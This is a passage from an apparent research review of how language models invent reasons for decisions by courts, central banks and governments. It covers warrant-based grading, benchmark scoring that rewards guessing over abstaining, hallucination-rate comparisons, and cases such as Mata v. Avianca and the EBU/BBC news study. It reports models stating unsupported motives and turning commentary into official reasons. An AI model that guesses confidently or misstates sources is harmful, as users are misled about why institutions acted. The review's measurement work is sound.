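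Neither test is enough to identify invented reasons. A faithfulness test that used the minutes as its reference would flag the Budget theory even if it were true. A test of factual correctness would probably pass it, because neither the minutes nor any other source contradicts it. In the study, annotators could consult outside sources when the reference answer was too short to settle a claim, but there may be no such source for a motive.

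Graders should therefore record separately whether the evidence supports a reason and whether the reason is true, with "unknown" allowed for the second. The Budget theory could be true by luck, and a well-sourced account can be misleading, as Robert Kennedy's memoir was.

### Hallucination as a failure of warrant

Lawyers face a similar problem when a real source doesn't justify the claim attached to it. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should evaluate legal hallucination as a failure of *warrant*, meaning that the law doesn't license what the model asserts. They write warrant as a relation *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* and a legal context *k*, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The relation holds if the authority:

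- exists
- supports the claim
- applies in that context
- is current on the relevant date
- has the status the model gives it, so that a dissent, for example, doesn't pass for binding law

In the main example, a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a model whether they have 30 days to appeal. The model wrongly says yes and cites a real, relevant rule that sets a 30-day deadline. Another part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

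This is an *attribution* failure, in which a claim is "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a real source that doesn't support it. In an *existence* failure, the source itself is invented, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, where lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Looking up the citation catches an existence failure, but to catch an attribution failure, someone has to read the source and compare it with the claim. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents still produce misgrounded claims.

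Taranukhin and Shwartz illustrate their scheme with a small pilot. They wrote three answers to each of six prompts: a default answer citing a real source, a broad refusal, and a careful answer limited to what the source supports. The 18 answers contained 42 pairs of claims and authorities. All 18 passed the checks for existence and relevance, because the pilot deliberately included no fabricated sources, but five of the six default answers failed on warrant. The refusals avoided false legal claims but withheld useful information that the sources supported. Since no deployed model wrote the answers, the pilot tests whether the labels can separate these failures and does not estimate how common they are.

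Only one of the six prompts is a question about a reason. The question is why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, and the default answer is that she wanted to leave marriage policy to the states, but she joined the majority. Her vote is easy to look up, so this is the easiest kind of invented reason to catch with a search. The pilot has no example of a plausible but unsupported reason for a vote that a judge really cast.

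### Applying warrant to ministries and boards

The scheme carries over well to an institution's stated reasons. The claim might be that a ministry dropped a plan because of its cost. The authority would be the minister's letter, the minutes or an official statement, and the context would include the date and who was entitled to speak for the ministry. Several of the labels that Taranukhin and Shwartz propose for the link between a claim and its source fit the Bank of England's decision:

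- **Contradiction:** the minutes refute the claim that the committee thought inflation had yet to peak.
- **No address:** the minutes are on topic but don't speak to the claim that the committee was waiting for the Budget.
- **Partial support:** Lombardelli's paragraph supports the point about credibility as her reason, but not as the committee's.
- **Out of scope:** the minutes of the 2026 rise are not evidence of why the committee held the rate a year earlier.

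Taranukhin and Shwartz check only consequential claims, meaning those that could change what a user does. Reasons can easily be consequential. A borrower who thinks the Bank is only waiting for the Budget might put off fixing a mortgage rate, hoping for a cut soon afterwards, while one who thinks the Bank fears persistent inflation might fix it now.

The scheme also covers cases where no authority exists, because *a* can be a statement that there is none. When X suspended Grok and published only its standard notice, a model could have reported the notice and added that X had given no specific reason.

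An invented reason can be harder to check than an invented fact because no document has the authority to settle what a motive was. If a valid rule sets a 60-day deadline, the deadline is 60 days because the rule makes it so. Minutes that record a motive are only evidence of it.

Sources on motives are also ranked differently from sources on law. A higher court outranks a lower one, and a current rule replaces an old one. But a junior official's email may be better evidence of a motive than a minister's signed memo, and an older document is often better because its author didn't yet know what would happen. Mann's testimony was more detailed than her paragraph in the minutes, but she gave it after the Budget, when hindsight could have affected her answer. A grader would have to weigh such evidence, and two careful graders might well disagree.

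### Is a causal claim just another factual claim?

A skeptic might argue that invented reasons don't need a separate category, because "The Budget delayed a rate cut" is true or false like any other claim about the past, and researchers already have labels for claims they can't verify. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on detecting hallucinations, describes one scheme that separates contradictory statements from unverifiable ones, and others that label relation errors, reasoning errors and opinions stated as fact. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies both contradicted and unverifiable claims as "factuality hallucination".

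An invented reason is a factual claim, and some invented events, such as a remark at a private dinner, are just as hard to look up. But invented reasons should still be counted separately, because progress on easier errors can hide them. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that most papers on hallucination measure a single error rate. If a search tool stopped a model from inventing cases and dates, that rate would fall even if the model invented as many reasons as before.

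Evaluation methods that split an answer into small claims and verify each one can also miss the causal link. For the Budget theory, a checker could confirm that a Budget was coming and that the Bank held its rate, then approve the answer without asking whether the Bank would otherwise have cut it. People may also be slow to give up an invented cause once they believe it, which is another practical reason to count these errors separately.

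The vocabulary in this field is inconsistent. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses "confabulation" for errors that a model repeats however the prompt is worded, so Grok's shifting accounts of its suspension would probably not qualify. "Causal hallucination" also has an established meaning other than a confabulated explanation. In event causality identification, a model reads a passage and decides whether it presents one event as causing another. *SERE* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal hallucination" for a model's tendency to find too many causal links in this task, and *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (Zhao and Yan, 2026) proposes a rate to measure it.

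In that research, a causal link counts as correct only if the passage supports it. If the passage mentions the coming Budget and then the Bank's decision without connecting them, a model that reports a causal link has made an error, even if the Budget did influence Bailey. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023), an early evaluation, found that ChatGPT had a serious problem with causal hallucination but was good at generating causal explanations. A tendency to infer causal links between events mentioned together might contribute to invented reasons for institutional decisions, but these studies don't test that.

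## Why do language models supply a reason they do not have?

Language models often give a reason for a decision, such as a council's closure of a library, when they could answer that they have no evidence. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but have mostly tested these on invented facts such as birthdays and paper titles. The best-supported explanation is that developers judge models with tests that reward guessing. There is much less evidence that a famous institution's name makes a model more likely to answer, or that web search leads models to present commentary as an official reason.

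### Training text is full of explanations

An article that asks why a council made a decision usually offers an answer, and people who don't know the reason rarely publish an article saying so. A model trained to predict such text will learn that explanations follow "why" questions. The question also presupposes that there is a reason to give, which may make the model more likely to supply one.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue along these lines in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing*. They use "over-abduction" to mean the tendency to give an explanation when nothing justifies one. Abduction is the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. In one of their examples, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thickened oil, then picks the battery, much as a mechanic would.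 This works well when the common explanation is the right one. A model asked about the library might give money as the reason in the same way, and it would often be right.

Floridi and colleagues suggest that training text rarely includes an AI admitting ignorance, but they don't measure how often it does. More such admissions might not help much. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that pretraining, the first stage of training, produces errors even if the text contains no falsehoods and many examples of "I don't know".

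Their argument compares writing a statement with the easier job of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting, by accepting each statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it sorts badly, it must also write errors:

*err* ≥ 2 × *mis* − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

Here *err* is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and *mis* is how often the model misclassifies statements when half are valid and half are errors. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of plausible valid and erroneous statements. *δ* measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to keep this mismatch small.

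If the training text never gives a person's birthday, a model asked for it has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses to choose from, the right date and "I don't know". The ratio of valid responses to errors, |*V*| / |*E*|, is therefore only about 0.005. The model can't tell the right date from the others, so its rate of misclassifying responses, *mis*, is large, and so is its rate of generating errors, *err*. In a simplified setting, the share of false answers after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues mention town meeting notes as another source of facts that appear only once, and a council's reasons for closing a library could easily be among them.

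This result is weaker for reasons than for birthdays. If there were only four plausible wrong reasons for the closure, |*V*| / |*E*| would be 2/4 = 0.5, and the minimum error rate given by the formula would be much lower. Reasons also follow patterns, since councils often close libraries to save money. An invented reason is therefore more likely to be true than an invented birthday.

The theorem describes a model before further training, which could teach it to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can decline to answer the questions whose answers it could not find.

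### Why guessing pays

Developers train models further, and newer models make fewer errors. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mainly argues that the tests developers use to compare models often favor guessing over abstaining. On such tests, a model loses nothing by guessing, like a student in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

Suppose a model can give a reason that has a 50% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, answering averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, while abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, answering averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so abstaining is better. This table gives the average score for other cases.

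| Cost of a wrong answer | Random birthday (1 in 365) | Reason with a 50% chance | Reason with an 80% chance | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.99 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.99 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 |

In general, if a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above *L* / (1 + *L*). The threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 points and 90% for a penalty of 9. Even a small penalty discourages guessing a birthday at random, but it does much less to discourage giving a familiar reason. A model that is 80% sure a closure was due to money still gains, on average, by saying so when the penalty is 3 points. The score also depends only on whether the reason is right, so a model earns full marks for a confabulated explanation that happens to be true.

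Most tests have no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10, so it comes closest to testing "why" questions. Its scoring guide suggests that saying "I don't know" could rate below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

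In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how leaderboards that count only right answers affect a developer who wants to reduce errors. They put 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, then leading models. They then added a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably welcome that trade-off, but such a leaderboard would rank the safer version lower. The same happened with all four models.

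When the researchers also stated in the question how errors would be penalized, the models abstained more, but not enough. At the equivalent of a 3-point penalty, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by abstaining every time.

Other experiments change the incentive during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is good evidence that incentives affect guessing, at least on questions whose answers a program can check.

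Benchmarks rarely score invented reasons directly, because nobody can write an answer key for a motive that nobody has established. If benchmarks do encourage invented reasons, it is probably because models learn to answer factual questions and carry the habit over to questions about reasons. Human raters may have a more direct effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings can learn this preference. A rater who reads that a ministry dropped a plan over its cost usually can't check the claim, but can easily see that it answers the question. Weisser, in *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea*, criticizes OpenAI's explanation for leaving out the raters' role. He also says that ChatGPT was conspicuously cautious at first and that its developers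 changed this because users wanted more authoritative answers, but he gives no data.

Developers now have a small incentive to teach models to abstain, because doing so can improve the models' rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, bases 5% of its main Intelligence Index on how rarely a model guesses wrongly, although accuracy in the same test still counts for 10%. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the previous version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

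### How often current models guess

The test behind those figures is AA-Omniscience, which covers factual recall in areas such as law, business, health and software. In October and November 2026, the rates that Artificial Analysis published for leading models differed enormously:

| Model | Wrong answers as a share of questions it did not get right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
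| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

The two lower figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and the two higher ones from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google had released both Gemini models only to selected users when Artificial Analysis first reported on them.

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, so right answers are excluded. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not 59% of all questions. In the other 41% of those failures, it abstained or answered partially.

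A very accurate model can therefore have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest effort setting, answered 68% of the questions correctly, the best result on the page. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1's net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly two thirds of the 32% it didn't get right, a higher rate than Astra's. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Carbon, but also many more false ones.

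A year earlier, the rate was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The firm has since replaced many of the questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the new questions probably don't explain so large a fall between two Google models, from 88% to 4%. It seems developers can greatly reduce guessing when they try.

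None of these rates measures how often models invent reasons. The test questions have definite factual answers, and a model that does not guess a date might still explain a committee's vote, because a plausible reason is much easier to find than a plausible date. A model might also hedge more about motives than about facts, if it treats motives as a matter of debate.

### Does a familiar name suppress "I don't know"?

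*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces some of the internal steps that determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, answers a question or declines. It reports that features (patterns of internal activity) that favor declining are active by default, and that other features suppress them when the model recognizes a name. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but said it could not tell when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name.

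The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact requested. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They attribute the error to the model recognizing Karpathy's name, which suppressed its refusal to answer and led it to guess.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues reported a similar finding for other models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), identifying internal directions that distinguish known from unknown films, songs, cities and athletes. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made a model refuse questions about things it knew, and strengthening the "known" direction made it invent details about things it didn't. Because the researchers intervened on the model, this is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

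The names "Bank of England" and "Supreme Court" may have the same effect as "Andrej Karpathy". The model would recognize the institution, stop favoring a refusal, and make up the reason for a particular vote. This is an inference, because neither study asked about institutions or their reasons. It could be tested by attributing the same undocumented decision first to a famous body and then to an obscure one, and comparing how often a model declines to give a reason. Both studies also used models much smaller than today's best, and Anthropic reported that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

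### Reading causes from order and association

Once a model starts to answer, it has to get a cause from somewhere. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024), Joshi and colleagues trained models on synthetic text about relations between events, then asked which events caused which. The models tended to infer that the event mentioned first caused the other. When the researchers randomized the order of mention, the models still tended to treat an event that happened earlier as the cause of a later one. This is the *post hoc* fallacy of assuming that whatever came before something must have caused it.

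In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024), Yamin and colleagues found that models took two related shortcuts when asked about causes in stories. The models relied on the order of events, and on what usually causes what even when the story described something different. Rewording the task made their answers more reliable, so the models could reason better than they first showed.

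Both shortcuts could produce a reason for an institution's decision. The Bank of England held its rate before the November 2025 Budget and cut it afterwards, so the order of events suggests it had been waiting for the Budget. Grok posted about Gaza before X suspended its account, and social networks often suspend accounts over hate speech, so order and association both point to the posts. A careful journalist might start from the same clues. But the experiments tested models from 2024 or earlier on texts that contained the relevant events, so they don't show how often current models make this mistake about real institutions.

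### Do models infer explanations or imitate them?

Floridi and colleagues think that language models only appear to reason about causes. Philosophers describe inference to the best explanation as having two steps. A person thinks of several hypotheses, then compares how well each accounts for the evidence. In the paper's example, a user says that Alice found Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model lists slipping and fainting as possible causes and ranks slipping as more likely. On their account, the model reproduces the way people write about such comparisons, without testing the hypotheses against the world.

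One objection is that models solve difficult reasoning problems, sometimes better than people. Floridi and colleagues reply that a model may have seen many similar problems in training, and that small changes to a problem can make the model fail. That reply has become less convincing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 51% on FrontierCode v1.1, a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code. Memorized solutions are unlikely to explain that score.

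There is also evidence of inference inside models. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represented Texas internally before it answered Austin. When they replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento. The model was combining two facts, and changing the first changed its conclusion, as it would in real inference. This task is much simpler than explaining a committee's vote, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models only imitate the wording of reasoning.

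This dispute matters less to the problem of invented reasons than it might seem, because better inference makes a guess more accurate without providing evidence about the particular decision.

The dispute matters more for what developers can do about the problem. Floridi and colleagues say that a model has no awareness of its own ignorance. If that were entirely true, asking it to abstain when unsure would be pointless. But the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as the stated penalty for errors rose, so the models seem to have some usable information about how likely they are to be right, even if they are overconfident.

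### What web search adds

Search should help most when an institution has published its reasons, because the model can then report them. When it hasn't, the incentive to guess remains. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess whenever a search doesn't find a confident answer.

Web search can make a model's guess about a reason more convincing. Suppose a user asks why the Bank of England held its rate in November 2025. News analysis often addresses that question directly, so a search tool may rank it above the Bank's own minutes, which are long and cover much else. One page gives the 5–4 vote, and in another an accountants' body says rate-setters "likely" wanted to see the Budget first. The model then has to compress these into a short answer. "The Bank held its rate because it wanted to see the Budget first" reads more smoothly than a version that attributes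 the theory, but it leaves out both the accountants' body and the word "likely".

People make the same mistake, as some news outlets did with Grok's replies, and Grok's answer to The Hill may be a case of a model making it. But one incident and a plausible account of how search tools work are weak evidence, and they don't show how often it happens. A better test would give a model an institution's official reasons and outside commentary, then count how many of the commentators' theories it attributes to the institution. Repeating the test with the names and hedges removed from the commentary would show whether the model had been using them.

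## How often do models misstate the reasons of courts, governments and firms?

Nobody seems to have measured how often language models invent reasons for institutions' decisions. The closest evidence is about courts, because judges publish their reasons and researchers can compare a model's answer with the judgment. The evidence on governments comes from a large study of answers to news questions, but its results mix misstated reasons with missing links, outdated facts and lack of context. There is very little evidence on firms. Some of the headline figures are alarming, such as 63% for court holdings and 45% for news answers, but none measures how often models invent motives.

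### Early tests on court rulings

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested what GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 knew about US federal court decisions. They sampled 5,000 published decisions each from the district courts, the appeals courts and the Supreme Court, and set the models fourteen tasks of increasing difficulty. The developers have long since replaced all four models, so the results are not a guide to how often today's models go wrong.

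Dahl and colleagues tested models on fourteen legal tasks, nine of which they could check against legal databases. In the easiest tasks, the models had to say whether a case existed, which court decided it and who wrote the opinion. In harder ones, they had to say whether the court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision, or whether two Supreme Court rulings agreed. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of specific, verifiable questions, and Llama 2 on 88%. The models did about as well as random guessing when asked whether two rulings agreed.

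All four models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about district courts. A famous name may make a model more likely to guess, but models are also trained on more text about famous institutions, so fame could increase or reduce errors overall.

Two tasks came closer to testing whether models know a court's reasons. In one, the model had to state the main legal question before the court. In the other, it had to state the central holding, meaning the legal principle that the decision stands for. But a holding is different from the reasoning behind it. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court held that a court may not uphold an agency's order on grounds the agency never gave, because Congress had entrusted that judgment to the agency and not to the courts. A model could state this holding correctly, invent the reason for it, and still get full marks on a test of holdings.

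No database lists the correct holding of every case, so Dahl and colleagues asked models each question twice, with a temperature setting that let the answers vary. They then had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other, after checking that its judgments were about as reliable as a person's. Since contradictory answers can't both be right, they counted each contradiction as a hallucination. By this measure, models hallucinated on at least 59% of queries about the core legal question and at least 63% of those about the central holding.

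These are lower bounds because a model that gives the same wrong answer twice goes undetected. For example, GPT-4 seemed to do well on questions about what happened after a Supreme Court ruling, but mostly because it kept answering that the litigation had ended there, when many cases go back to a lower court. Invented reasons could easily go undetected in the same way, since a model that has learned that councils close libraries to save money will probably give that reason both times.

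In another respect the bounds are weaker than they look. If the two answers contradict each other in *c* out of *N* cases, then:

- the share of cases with at least one wrong answer ≥ *c* / *N*
- the share of all answers that are wrong ≥ *c* / (2*N*)

If a model gives the right holding half the time and a different wrong one each remaining time, two answers to the same question will both be right in 25% of cases and contradict each other in the other 75%, although only 50% of its answers are wrong. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so a contradiction rate of 63% means that at least 31.5% of individual answers were wrong. The real share was probably much higher, given how badly the same models did on questions whose answers could be checked against databases.

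### Legal research tools

Legal research companies sell tools that search a database of real documents and pass the results to a language model. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters said this method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw tool. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with more than 200 legal questions. They registered their design in advance and checked every answer by hand.

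The three commercial tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest rate and answered only 42% of the questions accurately, compared with 65% for LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about half as often as the Westlaw tool, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, meaning that it refused to answer, gave accurate but irrelevant information, or cited nothing. A tool can lower its hallucination rate by giving more incomplete answers without becoming much more useful.

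Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or falsely asserted that a source supported a claim. The second criterion would cover an answer that cited a real judgment for a reason the judge never gave. But the published range combines both kinds of error across questions about deadlines, procedural rules and many other topics, so it does not show how often the tools misreported a court's reasoning.

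Two of the examples illustrate the difference. The Westlaw tool attributed a statement to the federal bankruptcy rules that does not appear in them. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A search would have confirmed that the case exists, but the tool treated the court's former position as its current one. Explaining the Bank of England's 2026 decision with its reasons from 2025 would be a similar mistake.

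Magesh and colleagues suggest why searching real documents doesn't prevent these errors. Search tools usually look for similar wording, so they can return a passage that sounds relevant but comes from the wrong jurisdiction or period. Judges also write for lawyers who already know the background. And for some questions, no available document gives a definite answer. The last problem is the most serious for motives, because a better search can't find a reason that nobody recorded.

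The companies have had time to improve these products, and the models inside them have improved a lot, so a test of the 2026 versions might well produce a much lower figure. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still cited the 17% to 33% range in 2026, along with a federal appeals case from that year, as evidence that such tools hallucinate. Artificial Analysis's test of current models includes law, but its questions have definite factual answers and don't require accounts of a judge's reasoning.

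### Real cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI errors in legal filings, called *AI Hallucination Cases*. A case normally qualifies if a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation alone usually isn't enough. The list had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

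Most coverage of Charlotin's list is about invented cases, but he also records false quotations and misrepresented cases. Three of his entries show how much the mix of these errors varies.

| Case | Invented cases | False quotations | Misrepresented cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| *Coomer v. Lindell* (2025) | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| *Matter of Matos* (2025) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

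*Mata* is the standard example of invented cases, but Charlotin also found seven misrepresentations in it. In *Coomer*, where the entry lists seven AI tools, misrepresentations slightly outnumber inventions. In *Matos*, for which Charlotin lists no invented cases, the court publicly censured the lawyer.

The total of 2,334 counts each filing once, whether it contains one invented case or three misdescribed rulings, so it doesn't show how many rulings were misdescribed. Some misdescribed rulings also don't involve a misstated reason, because a lawyer can get the outcome, the facts or the legal rule wrong instead. Misdescribed rulings are also harder to blame on AI than invented cases. Very few lawyers would make up a case, but lawyers were stretching real precedents long before language models existed.

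Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI, so even a perfect count of misdescribed rulings would not give a rate. Robert reports 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026, which would be nearly 4% of filings written with AI if there were 10,000 that quarter, but less than 0.04% if there were a million. Courts also miss some errors, and the list probably understates misdescriptions more than inventions because misdescriptions are harder to catch.

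The cases on Charlotin's list are not typical of legal work either. Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Of the 2,184 entries on the list on 12 October 2026, 1,492 came from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information there is easier to get. Another tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), counts suspected cases along with confirmed ones, so its 100 British cases are not comparable with Charlotin's.

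The number of cases seemed to fall during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 when Robert wrote, with more than a month to go. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem overall. He may be right, but some of the fall could be due to delays in recording cases. The list grew by 150 between Vaquill's count and Robert's article, but only 117 cases were from the fourth quarter. If both counts are accurate, at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters, whose totals may still be rising.

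Subtler errors could also remain even if fewer cases are invented. Robert links to a report suggesting that this may be happening. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. The rulings he cited were real, but he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks and kept the false account of what the rulings said. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

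### The Deloitte report

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte Australia report that contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The report reviewed the computer system that applies automated penalties to welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it also cited academic works that did not exist. In October the department published a corrected version, which removed the quotation and disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000.

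The nonexistent papers are ordinary factual hallucinations. The quotation is closer to an invented reason, because it credited a real court ruling with a statement about the law that the judge had not written. A department relying on it could have misunderstood why the court ruled as it did, and therefore what its own system had to do. The disclosure does not show that the model wrote the quotation, though that seems the most likely explanation. This is one report, and it came to light because a specialist happened to read the references closely.

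### News questions about governments

The largest study of governments is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Journalists reviewed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They rated a problem as significant if it could materially affect the answer, for instance by misleading a reader.

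They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants. An answer could fail on sourcing because it had no links, even if everything in it was true, and 42% of Gemini's answers had none.

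Several of the questions asked for reasons, including why the US bombed Yemen, why Justin Trudeau resigned, why Trump wants to buy Greenland and why he renamed the Gulf of Mexico. The journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 46% of answers about Yemen but only 16% of those about Greenland. Each question had about 90 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The EBU suggests that assistants struggle with complicated timelines, as in Yemen, and do better on stories that change slowly. The Trudeau question was among neither the six worst nor the six best, so its rate was between 18% and 38%. These rates also count errors unrelated to motive, so an answer about Yemen could be marked down for a wrong date even if it explained the motive correctly.

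The individual examples are more useful here than the percentages. The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists causal connections that the evidence does not support as one type of error, but misstated reasons also appear under several other types.

| What the assistant answered | What the evidence showed | How the EBU and BBC classed it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot implied that Elon Musk resigned as Trump's adviser over an alleged Nazi salute. | No public evidence linked the two. | False causal relation |
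| Gemini described US tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items". | The White House said it was punishing both countries for not acting on fentanyl trafficking. | Lack of fidelity to a source |
| ChatGPT explained that renaming the *Persian* Gulf was meant to show American influence and support allies. | Trump had renamed the Gulf of Mexico. | Confused entities |
| Perplexity called Trump's tariff formula "politically motivated". | Neither of the cited articles said so. | Editorialization |
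| Copilot stated that US tariffs matched those of its trading partners. | This was the White House's claim, and several economists had refuted it. | Opinion presented as fact |

The Musk answer is the clearest confabulated explanation of the five, because the assistant connected two real events, his resignation and the argument about the salute, without evidence. Gemini's fentanyl answer is a different mistake. The source it cited contained the true stated reason, but Gemini turned that reason into a description of the goods. ChatGPT's answer about the Persian Gulf makes both main kinds of error, because it gave a motive for a decision that nobody had made.

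Getting the order of events wrong can also change the apparent reason for a decision. When asked about Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction a court had quashed, ChatGPT said the police reopened the investigation after his exoneration. They had reopened it while his appeal was under way. The error makes it look as if the police acted only because the court's decision forced them to, and the BBC's evaluator called it materially unfair to the police.

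The rate for opinion presented as fact was 6%, with similar rates for all four assistants. This category matters because it includes answers that drop "the White House says" from a stated reason. But it also includes politicians' views on other subjects and opinions credited to the wrong person. In Czechia, for instance, Copilot presented a politician's praise of NATO as fact.

Editorialization means adding a judgment that the cited source does not contain. The journalists found significant cases in 141 of the 2,221 answers that referred to their own organization's news, which is also 6%. Gemini had the highest rate, at 11%. Most of the published examples are evaluative words such as "simplistic" or "positive", and only a few are claims about motive. Adding the two 6% figures would not give a valid estimate of how often models misstate reasons, because the categories overlap, cover much besides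 reasons, and leave out the fentanyl and Musk answers, which the EBU and BBC classified as accuracy problems.

Some invented reasons may not have been counted in any category. In an answer for the Belgian broadcaster VRT, Perplexity wrote that Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico "to emphasize the American character of the region". The published comments criticize the answer's irrelevant sources but don't mention the motive. One of the three articles cited may have supported the motive well. But a plausible motive is easy to overlook, especially for a journalist who is already checking names, dates, links and quotations. Some participants reported that a single answer could take hours to check.

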